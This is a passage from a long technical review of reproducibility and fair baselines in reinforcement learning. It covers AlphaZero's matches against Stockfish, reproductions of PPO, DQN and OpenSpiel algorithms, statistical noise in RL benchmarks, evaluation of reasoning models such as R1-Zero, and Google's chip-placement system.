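In chess, DeepMind could run the baseline itself because Stockfish is open source. The dispute was about how DeepMind ran it. The preprint reported that AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. A setup that weakened Stockfish by 100 points would be enough to explain the whole result.

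Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the match result "not particularly meaningful" in a statement to Chess.com (Doggers, *AlphaZero Chess*; reposted on Lichess by Pineta, *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*). He objected to Stockfish's settings and to the fixed minute per move. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of effort into making it recognise critical positions and spend extra time on them, and a fixed time per move makes that work useless. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) quotes a similar objection from the researcher and chess player Jose Camacho Collados. In most competitions, each side has a fixed amount of time for the whole game and decides how to divide it between moves.

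In DeepMind's own work on AlphaGo, a formula for dividing time between moves beat a fixed 30 seconds per move by 119 points, which suggests how much time allocation can matter. That result is for Go, and the formula may also have used more time in total, so the figure does not apply directly to Stockfish.

Another objection concerned the hash table, where a chess program stores positions it has analysed so that it need not analyse them again. DeepMind gave Stockfish 1 GB. At 70 million positions per second, Stockfish examines 4.2 billion positions in a minute, which left about a quarter of a byte for each. In *Alpha Zero*, a post on the Open Chess forum, BB+ criticised the small table and pointed out that the paper did not name the machine that ran Stockfish's 64 threads. DeepMind changed most of these conditions for the *Science* paper.

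| Condition | Preprint, December 2017 | *Science*, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games in the main match | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads, machine not stated | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Endgame tables | not mentioned | yes |
| Other matches in chess | 100 games from each of 12 common openings | common openings, tournament openings, a newer Stockfish, an opening book, less time for AlphaZero |
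| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Score and Elo lead | 64%, 100 points | 57.5%, 52 points |

ChessBase's *Full AlphaZero paper is published* (2018) describes the second match's result as roughly the same as the first's, at +104 Elo, but 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses give a lead of about 52. The article also gives the first match's hash table as 32 MB, a thirtieth of the preprint's figure. The fall from 100 to 52 points is larger than chance would explain, since a margin of two standard errors puts the lead at about 67 to 135 points in the first match and 44 to 61 in the second. Better conditions for Stockfish probably account for part of the fall. Longer thinking times may also have contributed, because they tend to produce more draws, which compress Elo differences.

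DeepMind addressed most of the objections in a second match. chess24 summarised the complaints about the first match as too little hash memory, an unusual number of cores and the limit of one minute per move, and DeepMind changed all three. AlphaZero also played a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and a version with a strong opening book, and it won every match. Against the version with the book, AlphaZero chose some of its early moves at random to avoid repeating games, which led to some extra losses.

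Hardware was the hardest objection to answer because Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and cannot use TPUs. Lai, posting as matthewlai, explained that AlphaZero had 44 processor cores only because its machine came with them, and that most of them were idle. DeepMind described each of AlphaZero's four first-generation TPUs as roughly as fast as a high-end graphics card. A more useful answer is that AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, so it would very likely have won on hardware several times slower. However, DeepMind played all of these games itself, and outsiders could not repeat them without AlphaZero's network.

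### Settings that suit only one side

Comparisons within a single project can also go wrong. Minigo's v12 networks learned from searches that gave untried moves the parent position's value, while its v15 networks learned from searches that treated untried moves as losses.

Comparing v12 with v15 in the same search program favors one of them, because the program must use a single first-play value for both. With the parent's value, v15 would lose the deep search it had learned to rely on, and with the loss value, v12 would run with a kind of search that was never used in its training. In *Results*, Minigo's developers wrote that they wanted to run each network with the setting that suited it. This was awkward, because two separate programs then had to share the memory of the same GPU or TPU.

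Identical settings therefore do not guarantee a fair match. They are appropriate for testing which network judges positions better in a given search, though the result holds only for that search. A test of which system plays better needs each side to use its own settings. An outsider who rebuilt AlphaZero and tested an old Leela Chess Zero network in the rebuilt search would face the same problem, because that network was trained with a different temperature rule and first-play value.

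When developers change several settings at once or in the middle of a run, they may not know which change made their own program stronger. Minigo's run v10 differed from v9 in five main ways, and testing each one alone would have required five more runs, each taking two and a half weeks on hundreds of TPUs.

Leela Chess Zero was in a similar position in December 2018. Its developers tried AlphaZero's newly published settings until about 17 December and lowered the learning rate two days later. The program improved immediately. The lower learning rate is the most likely cause, because lowering it usually brings a sudden gain in strength, but some of the gain may have come from the new settings. The developers did not take the time to test the settings separately because their best network was old, the project had made no progress for almost six months, volunteers were leaving, and they wanted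 a new network ready for a tournament.

### QZero and AlphaGo's published ratings

Some recent work still uses DeepMind's published numbers as the baseline. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, present QZero, a program that learns Go by self-play without any tree search. They trained it on seven GPUs for five months, then had it play people on an online Go platform, where it settled at a rank of 5 dan. They estimate that this rank corresponds to an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100, and compare this with about 2,200 for AlphaGo without search and 3,055 for AlphaGo Zero without search. They conclude that QZero performs comparably to AlphaGo.

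QZero never played AlphaGo, so the comparison is valid only if a point on the platform's scale equals a point on DeepMind's. QZero's rating comes from games against the platform's human players, whereas DeepMind calculated its ratings from games between programs and tied them to matches with professionals. Even if the scales agreed, QZero's deficit of 100 to 200 points would give it an expected score of 24% to 36% against AlphaGo without search. The version that beat Lee Sedol used search and had a rating of 3,739.

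Liu and Wang compare QZero's strength with AlphaGo's, but they compare its compute with AlphaZero's. QZero used seven GPUs and AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs, but AlphaZero reached a far higher level, so the compute comparison does not show that QZero is efficient.

KataGo would make a better baseline for both. QZero's training took 2.9 GPU-years, about twice KataGo's 1.4. The two projects used different GPUs, but Tian and colleagues expected most recent NVIDIA cards to perform comparably for this kind of work. KataGo's networks are public, so one could play QZero's directly, with search turned off on both sides. QZero might well lose, but that would not refute Liu and Wang's main claim that a program can learn strong Go without any search. They changed the settings frequently during the first two months, so their final table of settings does not fully describe how they trained the program.

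### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

Equal tuning is the most important condition for a fair comparison and the easiest to neglect. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tuned all 15 of its baselines on 50 training games and froze the chosen values before the final evaluation, which included games not used for tuning. The best exploration constant for PUCT search was 5.0, whereas the untuned default was 2.0. The default served as a reference during the development of new algorithms but not in the final tournaments, where it would have made the new algorithms look better. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) finds that, on other tasks, tuning can change the ranking of published baselines.

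A paper should therefore state how many configurations were tried for each system, how many games were used to test them, and how the final one was chosen. It should also report the exploration constant, the scale on which the search counts results, and the first-play value together, because none of them has a clear meaning without the others.

Two programs usually cannot have both equal thinking time and equal rollouts, because a larger network takes longer for each rollout. Matches with equal rollouts show how well each program uses the positions it evaluates, and matches with equal time show which program plays better on the chosen machine. Wu reported both. When the programs need different hardware, as AlphaZero and Stockfish do, the best substitute is a series of matches that give one side less and less time, which shows how large a hardware advantage would be needed to explain the result.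 Each side should manage its own clock and use the memory and settings its developers recommend.

For training, a paper needs to report the number and type of chips used for self-play and for learning, the hours they ran, and the number of games and positions. If DeepMind had also published the number of chips AlphaGo Zero used for self-play, readers could have worked out whether AlphaZero learned more efficiently.

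The match has to be long and varied enough. A true lead of 20 Elo points is an expected score of 52.9%, and without draws it takes about 1,200 games for that lead to stand two standard errors above an even result. The games should start from many different openings, because a thousand nearly identical games provide much less evidence than a thousand varied ones. They should also be new games, not the ones the team used to choose its settings and checkpoint.

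## Do reproductions elsewhere in deep reinforcement learning find the same thing?

Reproductions in other branches of deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by rewarding what they do, mostly find the same trouble with undocumented settings. Researchers there could also measure how much results vary by chance alone, which the AlphaZero rebuilders lacked the resources to do.

### The early studies: one method, several programs

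The best-known early study is *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, a 2018 conference paper by Henderson, Islam and colleagues. It tested methods that teach simulated robots to move, including the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah. Each method trains a policy, the network that chooses the robot's actions. For two of the methods, TRPO and DDPG, the team ran three public implementations of each with the same hyperparameters. The scores below are average total rewards over five training runs of 2 million steps.

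| Method | Program | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Original code, 2015 | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| TRPO | rllab, 2016 | 1,303 | 834 |
| TRPO | OpenAI Baselines, 2017 | 2,828 | 205 |
| DDPG | OpenAI Baselines, 2017 | 1,632 | 4,198 |
| DDPG | rllabplusplus, 2016 | 593 | 2,771 |
| DDPG | rllab, 2016 | 749 | 1,573 |
| PPO | OpenAI Baselines, 2017 | 2,790 | 2,201 |

PPO's inventors designed it to improve on TRPO. On HalfCheetah, PPO scores more than ten times as much as OpenAI's implementation of TRPO, but 262 points more than the original TRPO code. That 262-point lead is less than the standard error of the difference (about 350). A researcher could choose either implementation in good faith, and the choice would affect whether PPO appears to be clearly better.

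The settings also depended on each other, as they did in AlphaGo. PPO's score on Hopper fell from 2,790 to 61 when the policy network had layers of 400 and 300 units instead of 64 and 64. The larger network's policy changed about 33 times as much at each update, so the limits on update size probably needed new values too.

Another result resembles the confusion over AlphaZero's value scale. Users of DDPG often multiply all rewards by a constant such as 0.1. This does not change which behaviour is best, but on HalfCheetah DDPG failed to learn when the constant was below 0.01. Adding a normalisation step inside the network changed the effect of this scaling.

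Henderson and colleagues then ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings and different random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, which determines the network's initial weights and the random actions it tries. They split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like the results of different methods, and the difference between them had a p-value of 0.0016.

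That p-value is probably too small. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and the paper does not explain how the team chose this one. The test also compared whole learning curves, whose neighbouring points are not independent. Still, *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every paper in Henderson's literature review, and Henderson's own, used five seeds or fewer, which is no more than one of these groups.

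*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, a personal account from the same period, describes a programmer's attempt to rebuild a method from OpenAI and DeepMind that learns from people's preferences between video clips. The programmer expected the project to take three months, but it took eight and cost about $850 in computing. Near the end, the programmer reran the settings that had worked on the simplest task, and only one run in three succeeded.

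If a correct program succeeds a third of the time, there is a 30% chance that three runs in a row will all fail, and the programmer will then look for a bug that does not exist. A program with a bug can also train successfully. In one case, the programmer found a mistake in the network code and corrected it, and training stopped working.

### How much of PPO's gain came from the code?

TRPO and PPO both limit how far one update can change the policy, because the data show only how the current policy behaves. TRPO explicitly limits the average difference between the old and new policies. PPO uses clipping, which takes less computation. It divides the new probability of an action by the old one and stops rewarding changes once this ratio leaves a range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. Most readers thought clipping was the reason for PPO's better scores.

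Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that the standard PPO program contains nine features that the PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, the program rescales rewards, normalises the robot's sensor readings, lowers the learning rate during training and initialises the network's weights in a special way. None of these features is specific to PPO, so the team built a PPO without them and a TRPO with them, and trained at least 80 networks for each score.

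| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without the extra features | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the extra features | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO as released | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

On Walker2d, PPO as released beats plain TRPO by 501 points. Without the extra features, PPO is slightly worse than TRPO, so by this comparison the features account for the whole gain. But adding the features to TRPO gains only 259 points, and then switching to PPO gains the other 242. The features' share of the gain therefore depends on the order in which the parts are added. It is 52% or 111% on Walker2d, 79% or 90% on Hopper, and 60% or 202% on Humanoid. In every case it is more than half.

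TRPO with the extra features beats PPO on Humanoid, by 1,030 to 806. This comparison favours TRPO, though, because the team searched for the best combination of features for TRPO but gave PPO the standard set. The study shows that tuning both algorithms equally is hard, even for people who set out to do it. In their acknowledgements, Engstrom et al. also thank a colleague for finding a bug in their first versions of PPO and TRPO.

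They then removed clipping from PPO and kept the other features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as indistinguishable from full PPO, which is true on Humanoid, where the scores were 831 and 806, but not on Walker2d. There, PPO without clipping scored 2,867 against 3,292, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

Clipping matters less than expected partly because it has no effect on the first step of an update. The old and new policies start out identical, so every ratio is 1, inside the allowed range. A large first step can move a ratio far outside that range, and clipping does nothing to bring it back. In the team's measurements, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit. How far the policy moves depends on the learning rate and its decay schedule, and that schedule is one of the nine features.

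Other teams have extended the list. The survey for economists cites a count of 37 details that a programmer needs to reproduce PPO on Atari games, and identifies the handling of time limits as the most important. Suppose a simulated robot earns 1 point per step for staying upright, and future points are discounted by 1% per step. A position from which the robot could stay upright forever is worth 100 points. If the simulation stops at a time limit and the program records this as a fall, it gives the last position a value of 1. The learning rule is correct, but the program has misrecorded why the simulation ended. Minigo's developers had a similar problem when they gave untried moves a value of 0.

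### Rebuilding DQN

DQN, which DeepMind published in 2015, learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. DeepMind put the program online, which it never did for AlphaZero. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017) rebuilt DQN with different software and compared its scores with the published ones on three games.

| Game | Rebuilt DQN | Published DQN |
|---|---|---|
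| Pong | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Breakout | 339 | 401 |
| Seaquest | 6,309 | 5,286 |

The reproduced scores are close to the originals, but the researchers needed the original program to get them that close. The paper's pseudocode implies that the network trains after every step, but the program trains it after every fourth. Before training starts, the program plays 50,000 random steps, and each game opens with a random number of idle moves. Most importantly, the program treats losing a life as the end of the game during training. In Seaquest, a network trained without this rule did much worse throughout. In Breakout, it caught up about halfway through training, but its scores varied more.

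The DQN paper also cites RMSProp, a standard formula for adjusting the network's weights, but the program uses a variant. Roderick and colleagues used the standard formula, cut the learning rate to a fifth of the published value, and attributed the gaps in the scores to the difference in formula. That difference alone is an odd explanation. The variant divides by a smaller number, so it takes larger steps at the same learning rate, and a programmer who switches to the standard formula would expect to need a higher rate. Something else in the two programs probably differed as well.

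Chance may explain the gaps just as well. DQN's average score in Breakout could fall from over 400 to about 200 with further training, so both teams saved the best checkpoint and reported its score, much as Facebook did with ELF OpenGo. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so the gap between scores of 339 and 401 is weak evidence of a real difference in performance.

### The algorithms in OpenSpiel

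DeepMind's OpenSpiel collection let outsiders check many learning algorithms at once. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, Walton and Lisy (2021) compared the results of its programs with those in the original papers. Most of their tests used small poker games. Walton and Lisy measured exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could win on average against the program's strategy. A score of 0 means nobody can exploit it.

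The reproductions matched or beat the published results for most of the algorithms, though often only after a new search for settings. The default settings mostly suited Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, while many original papers reported results for larger games. For Regression CFR, a learning rate of 0.001 was enough to beat the original paper's result. But OpenSpiel's version uses a neural network where the original used regression trees, so we can learn little about the original program from this result.

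Several attempts failed:

- **Exploitability Descent with neural networks.** It matched the paper on Kuhn poker, but not on Leduc poker or the card game Goofspiel. Some runs did not improve at all.
- **Three policy-gradient methods.** The final exploitability was comparable, but the learning curves were different. One method that had been the weakest of its group on Kuhn poker in the original paper improved relative to the others.
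- **Neural Replicator Dynamics.** A search over settings greatly improved OpenSpiel's default result but did not quite reach the original one.

The first failure also shows that Kuhn poker, like 9-by-9 Go for Minigo's developers, is too easy a test.

Walton and Lisy often had no numbers to compare their results with, so they traced the curves in published figures with a digitising tool. Their own report contains the kind of error they were trying to correct. For one algorithm, they tested 0.06 and 0.24 as starting values for the rate of random moves, but reported 0.6 as the best. They presumably meant 0.06, so a reader who used 0.6 would start with ten times as many random moves as intended.

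### Why a few runs mislead

The same method can score differently from one training run to the next, and averaging five runs reduces this noise by a factor of only about 2.2, the square root of five. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how much noise remains in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They took five methods for Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows two to three hours of play on each of 26 games, and trained each method 100 times per game, producing 13,000 trained networks. They then drew small groups of runs from this pool to see what a typical paper, with three to ten runs, might have reported.

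Researchers convert each Atari score to a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. They usually summarised a method by its median over the 26 games. Agarwal and colleagues found that it takes 50 to 100 runs per game to make the effect of chance on this median small. When they compared a method with itself, using 100 runs for each side, one could still appear 20% better. The median is also biased when there are few runs. For the method SPR, the median from five runs was 0.03 higher than from 100 runs, while SPR's average lead over a rival was 0.08.

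They recommend the interquartile mean instead, which pools the scores from all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.5 and 40, the ordinary mean is 5.4, almost entirely because of the 40. The interquartile mean is the average of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, which is 0.45. Scores as extreme as 40 are realistic, since two methods scored more than 50 times the human level on the game James Bond.

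The median would also have ignored the 40, but it depends on only the one or two middle scores. The interquartile mean uses half of the data, so it varies less between sets of runs, and researchers can detect a real improvement with far fewer runs. Its drawback is that a method can fail completely on a quarter of the games without any penalty. The team therefore also recommends reporting a range of plausible values and plotting the full distribution of scores.

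### Which rankings changed

On Atari 100k, the method OTR has a higher published median score than the method DER, but results from 100 runs of each suggest that DER may be better.

The comparison between DER and CURL changed for a different reason, which was how each method had been scored. CURL's published scores were based on the maximum during evaluation, while DER's were taken at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way as CURL, its results were far above those published for CURL. Much of the reported gain of another method, SUNRISE, over DER also came from this kind of scoring.

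In other benchmarks, the rankings mostly became uncertain. On six robot-control tasks from DeepMind, most methods did not consistently beat the methods their papers had claimed to improve on. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, the team estimated the chance that each supposedly better method would beat its predecessor on a randomly chosen game. Several estimates were only 50% to 70%. For UCB-DrAC against PLR, the estimate was 40% to 50%, so the older method was slightly more likely to win.

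More runs cannot correct a baseline's badly chosen settings, though.

### Do rankings survive equal tuning?

Even when two methods get equal tuning, the winner can depend on how much tuning that is. Suppose method A scores 100 with one in ten combinations of settings and 50 with the rest, while method B always scores 80. If researchers try one random combination for each, A averages 55 and loses. If they try ten and keep the best, A averages about 83 and wins. With 30 tries, A averages about 98. A is therefore the better choice for a laboratory with a large tuning budget, and B for an outsider with a small one.

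Recent studies have found both stable and unstable rankings of methods. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) plots the expected best score for variants of SAC, a popular method, against the number of random hyperparameter combinations tried. On tasks with continuous actions, such as robot control, one new variant led however many combinations were tried. On tasks with a few discrete actions, most of the variants overlapped almost completely at every tuning budget, and a rival method, PQN, gained most from extra tuning. The variant that led on continuous tasks fell to seventh on one task, MountainCar, when the study ranked methods by their typical score over all settings rather than by their best.

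In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, where rankings did change with tuning, the most influential setting depended on the tasks. It was the learning rate for every method on 54 Atari games, but it varied on 57 continuous-control tasks. For one method, ACT, the learning rate mattered most overall, but on five of those tasks the number of actions ACT carries out before receiving a new observation mattered more. Researchers who tune only the usual optimisation settings can therefore miss the one that matters most.

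A method's sensitivity to its settings is worth reporting. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to measure it and apply the measure to variants of PPO that normalise their data differently. They suggest that several of the variants' apparent improvements may come from a greater reliance on tuning. Such a variant would look better in the paper that introduced it than it would to someone using the default settings.

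The choice of tasks can hide how sensitive an algorithm is to its hyperparameters. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ran every combination of settings 250 times. On three classic control tasks that researchers often use together, DQN worked about equally well with a wide range of settings. Adding a fourth task, Lunar Lander, showed that DQN was sensitive to them. The benchmark requires one combination of settings that works across all tasks, so researchers can't tune separately for each one.

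Old baselines may have been undertuned for years. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) notes that DQN improved significantly when researchers replaced RMSProp with Adam, a different formula for updating the weights. With Adam, DQN's results overlap with those of C51, a later method that researchers had considered much better. In *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) explain that new methods either inherit their settings from older ones or get settings tuned specially for them, so researchers rarely tune the old method as carefully.

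### Reasoning models and the prompt that hid the baseline

The same questions have come up for language models since 2025. In January of that year, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. A companion model, R1-Zero, learned to do this through reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, one trained only to continue text. The model answers maths questions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful answers more likely. Several groups quickly published open reproductions, most of them starting from the much smaller Qwen2.5 models.

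Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that the wording around the question strongly affected the starting point. They tested the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five sets of maths problems:

| Text around the question | Accuracy before training | Gain if training reaches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 template | 7.9% | 32 points |
| Qwen's own template | 24.2% | 16 points |
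| None | 33.1% | 7 points |

Reinforcement learning brought the model to about 40% with each prompt format, provided the training questions were suitable. A paper that started from the R1 template could therefore report a gain more than four times as large as one that started from the bare question. Much of that gain would be the model recovering an ability that the template had suppressed. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.0% with the R1 template and 38.2% with no template.

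The paper's table also mixes scales. It lists the larger model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, as 0.2, while the neighbouring entries are percentages. The average in the same row is correct only if this entry is 20%.

Liu and colleagues also examined DeepSeek's training method, GRPO. It samples a group of answers to each question and rewards each answer by how much better it did than the group's average. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so if one wrong answer has 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and another has 2,000, each token of the longer answer gets only a tenth of the penalty. The model therefore learns to make its wrong answers longer. This bias could account for part of the growth in R1-Zero's answers, which many people had read as a sign that it was learning to reason.

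PPO's formula does not divide by length, so a group that used PPO should have avoided the problem. But the team checked five popular open-source PPO programs and found that all five did divide by length. Someone who implemented PPO from the formula would therefore have run a different method from someone who used one of these programs. When the team removed the division and a second normalisation from GRPO, accuracy stayed about the same and wrong answers became much shorter.

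DeepSeek had reported that R1-Zero had an "aha moment" in which it began to reevaluate its earlier reasoning. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek's base model on 500 problems and found that it already produced phrases like "wait" and "let's try again" before any reinforcement learning. They could test this because DeepSeek had released the networks. Shawul had asked DeepMind to do the same with AlphaZero.

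### How much of the gain in reasoning is noise?

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) first compares how developers evaluated 21 reasoning models. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word, ranged from 0 to 0.7, the maximum answer length from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and the number of attempts behind each reported score from 1 to 64. One model had no reported evaluation settings.

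They then measured how much such choices matter. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each correct answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. Changing only the random seed moved a model's score by up to 15 points, as did changing only the temperature. The same model's score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, even when the team averaged over several seeds. Two evaluation programs gave one model identical scores but gave another 22.2% and 17.7%. The team says programs generally differ by 1 to 2 points, which is less than the 4.5-point gap in its own example.

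They re-evaluated the models under one set of conditions, with ten seeds for the small benchmarks and a temperature tuned for each model. The Open-RS models showed no significant improvement over their starting model, although their developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points. Among the models trained from that same starting model by reinforcement learning, the team reports robust gains only for DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the starting model.

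This verdict is somewhat too harsh. The team's main figure compares average scores with the spread of single evaluations, but an average of ten evaluations is about three times as precise as a single one. Another model, FastCuRL, averaged 36.3%, which is more than three standard errors above the starting model's 28.7%. On the following year's AIME it scored 27.0% against the starting model's 22.3%, a little over two standard errors. The gain is smaller on new problems, as the team says, but some of it probably remains.

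Reinforcement learning clearly helped base models. The recipe of Liu and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500. Liu and colleagues, who had just exposed weak baselines, also reported a headline score of 43.3% on AIME 2024 (13 of 30 problems), based on one attempt per problem at temperature 0. Hochlehnert and colleagues could not reproduce it and got 28.0%, or between 8 and 9 problems. On AIME 2025, the trained model scored 8.8% and the untrained one 8.7%.

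The team also concludes that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions, generalises better than reinforcement learning. But some of the strongest examples are models that imitated solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, which had itself learned by reinforcement learning. These examples show that good solutions are valuable training data, but they don't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary for producing those solutions.

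### Training the same model again

These seeds affect only the evaluation. Running a finished model ten times shows how well that model performs, just as 400 games of Go show how strong one network is. Researchers have to repeat the training to find out whether the method would work again.

Some reproductions have begun to find the same thing. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a modified version, Cue-GRPO, in three training runs each. The table shows the model's accuracy on AIME problems with one attempt per problem and with 256 attempts, where one success is enough.

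| Training seed | One attempt: Cue-GRPO | One attempt: GRPO | 256 attempts: Cue-GRPO | 256 attempts: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.3% | 8.4% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| 42 | 8.6% | 7.6% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| 123 | 8.2% | 8.7% | 46.7% | 44.4% |

With one attempt, Cue-GRPO leads on only one of three seeds, and its average lead is 0.1 points. With 256 attempts, it leads on all three, by an average of 3.4 points. In both cases the lead is largest on seed 42, the paper's main experiment. Reporting that seed alone would have shown a one-point gain in single-attempt accuracy, which almost disappears when averaged over all three seeds.

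Other teams report much less variation. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5% over six sets of maths problems. The same runs varied by 2.3 points on AIME 2024 alone, so part of the stability comes from averaging over many problems. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trains models to write programs and reports standard deviations of at most about 0.5 points for a model with 32 billion parameters and up to 1 point for one with 7 billion.

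Large models are not always stable, however. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with identical settings. Two runs scored about 76% and the third scored 68.7%. This difference was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the study tested. The paper estimates that confirming its largest effect would take about 11 runs per version, and confirming an effect half that size would take about 40. The fine-tuning may not have involved reinforcement learning, and three runs give only a rough idea of how often the low score occurs.

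### Where the parallel with AlphaZero ends

Reproductions elsewhere in deep reinforcement learning find much the same kinds of missing detail. The conventions for handling lost lives in DQN, time limits in PPO and answer length in language models all change what the network learns, as does AlphaZero's convention for valuing an untried move. In each case, the published formula or pseudocode differed from the program that produced the results.

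Researchers can do less about the problem in AlphaZero reproductions because each training run takes far more computation. Liu and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model in 27 hours on eight GPUs, or 9 GPU-days. ELF OpenGo took 74 GPU-years, or about 27,000 GPU-days, roughly 3,000 times as much, although its GPUs were older and slower. Training ELF OpenGo 100 times, as Agarwal and colleagues did with their Atari methods, would take 7,400 GPU-years. Even the five runs that Henderson and colleagues considered too few would take 370 GPU-years.

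Go researchers can play as many games as they like in a match, because playing takes little compute compared with training. They can therefore measure a trained network's strength very precisely while knowing almost nothing about how much that strength would vary if they trained it again. For example, KataGo's lead over ELF is based on one training run of each.

Chance may affect AlphaZero's results less than those of simulated robot experiments. DeepMind reported that its repeated AlphaZero runs reached similar strength, whereas TRPO's runs on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot, differed widely. If chance does matter less for AlphaZero, the unspecified settings are the larger source of doubt there, while in the robot studies the effects of settings and chance are hard to separate. But DeepMind used its own settings, and nobody has repeated a full-scale reproduction with fixed settings to measure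 how much the results vary.

Training that needs less compute makes repetition possible again. Ten runs of KataGo, at 1.4 GPU-years each, would use less than a fifth of the GPU time of a single ELF run. For the largest systems, researchers still have to work with small substitutes. DeepSeek's base model for R1-Zero has 685 billion parameters, while most of the open reproductions trained models with 7 billion or fewer. They show that the method works on small models and which of its details matter there. Testing whether the same details matter at DeepSeek's scale is as hard as testing AlphaZero's settings was, because it would also require thousands of accelerators.

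## Does it help when authors supply the missing details afterwards?

DeepMind filled many of the gaps in the AlphaZero papers a year later, through pseudocode and forum answers, but never released the original program. Google released far more for its 2021 *Nature* paper on laying out computer chips with reinforcement learning. By 2024 its researchers had published a follow-up paper, code, instructions and a trained network. Outsiders still dispute how well the system works, and only part of the dispute comes from details missing from the original paper.

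### What the chip-placement system does

A chip consists of dozens of blocks. Each block contains macros, which are mostly memory units, and a much larger number of standard cells, which are small logic gates. Engineers have to position both so that the wires are short, signals arrive on time and no area is too crowded for wiring.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, treat this as a game for one player. A neural network places the macros one at a time on a grid. A conventional procedure then positions clusters of standard cells by treating the wires roughly like springs. Commercial software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate a finished layout, so the system learns from a quick estimate, the proxy cost:

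cost = wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density

The reward is the negative of this cost, and the network receives it only after placing the last macro. PPO then updates the network. The system pre-trains on up to 20 other blocks for 48 hours, then trains on the new block for up to six hours.

Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that the layouts were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Their main table covers five blocks and compares the system with human engineers and with RePlAce, an academic placement program. On all five blocks, the slowest signal missed its deadline by less than in the human layout, and wirelength ranged from 6% shorter to 0.3% longer. The claim is weaker for total delay, added up over all late signals, which was worse than in the human layout on three blocks, including 170 nanoseconds against 98 on one.

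### What outsiders had to work out

According to the paper, the code would be available "from the corresponding authors upon reasonable request". Communications of the ACM asked what counts as reasonable when a company's intellectual property conflicts with the interests of other researchers. Google published a version of the code, called Circuit Training, in January 2022. According to The Register (2023), an author correction two months later added a link to it. Jiang, Songhori and colleagues (2021) had already described the network's architecture in detail in *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning*, but they also replaced the procedure that positions the standard cells.

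Andrew Kahng, a chip-design researcher at the University of California, San Diego, had written a commentary for *Nature* when the paper appeared, predicting that the industry would try to replicate it. Kahng's own group then did so. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, found four main differences between the paper and the code:

- The code needs a starting position for every component, which the paper does not mention.
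- The paper sets both weights in the proxy cost to 0.01. The code used 0.5 for congestion and 1.0 for density, and Google's engineers advised 0.5 for both.
- In the paper, clusters of standard cells sit at the centres of grid cells. In the code they can sit elsewhere.
- The paper describes connections between components using the distance between registers, the circuits that hold data between steps. The code uses only direct connections.

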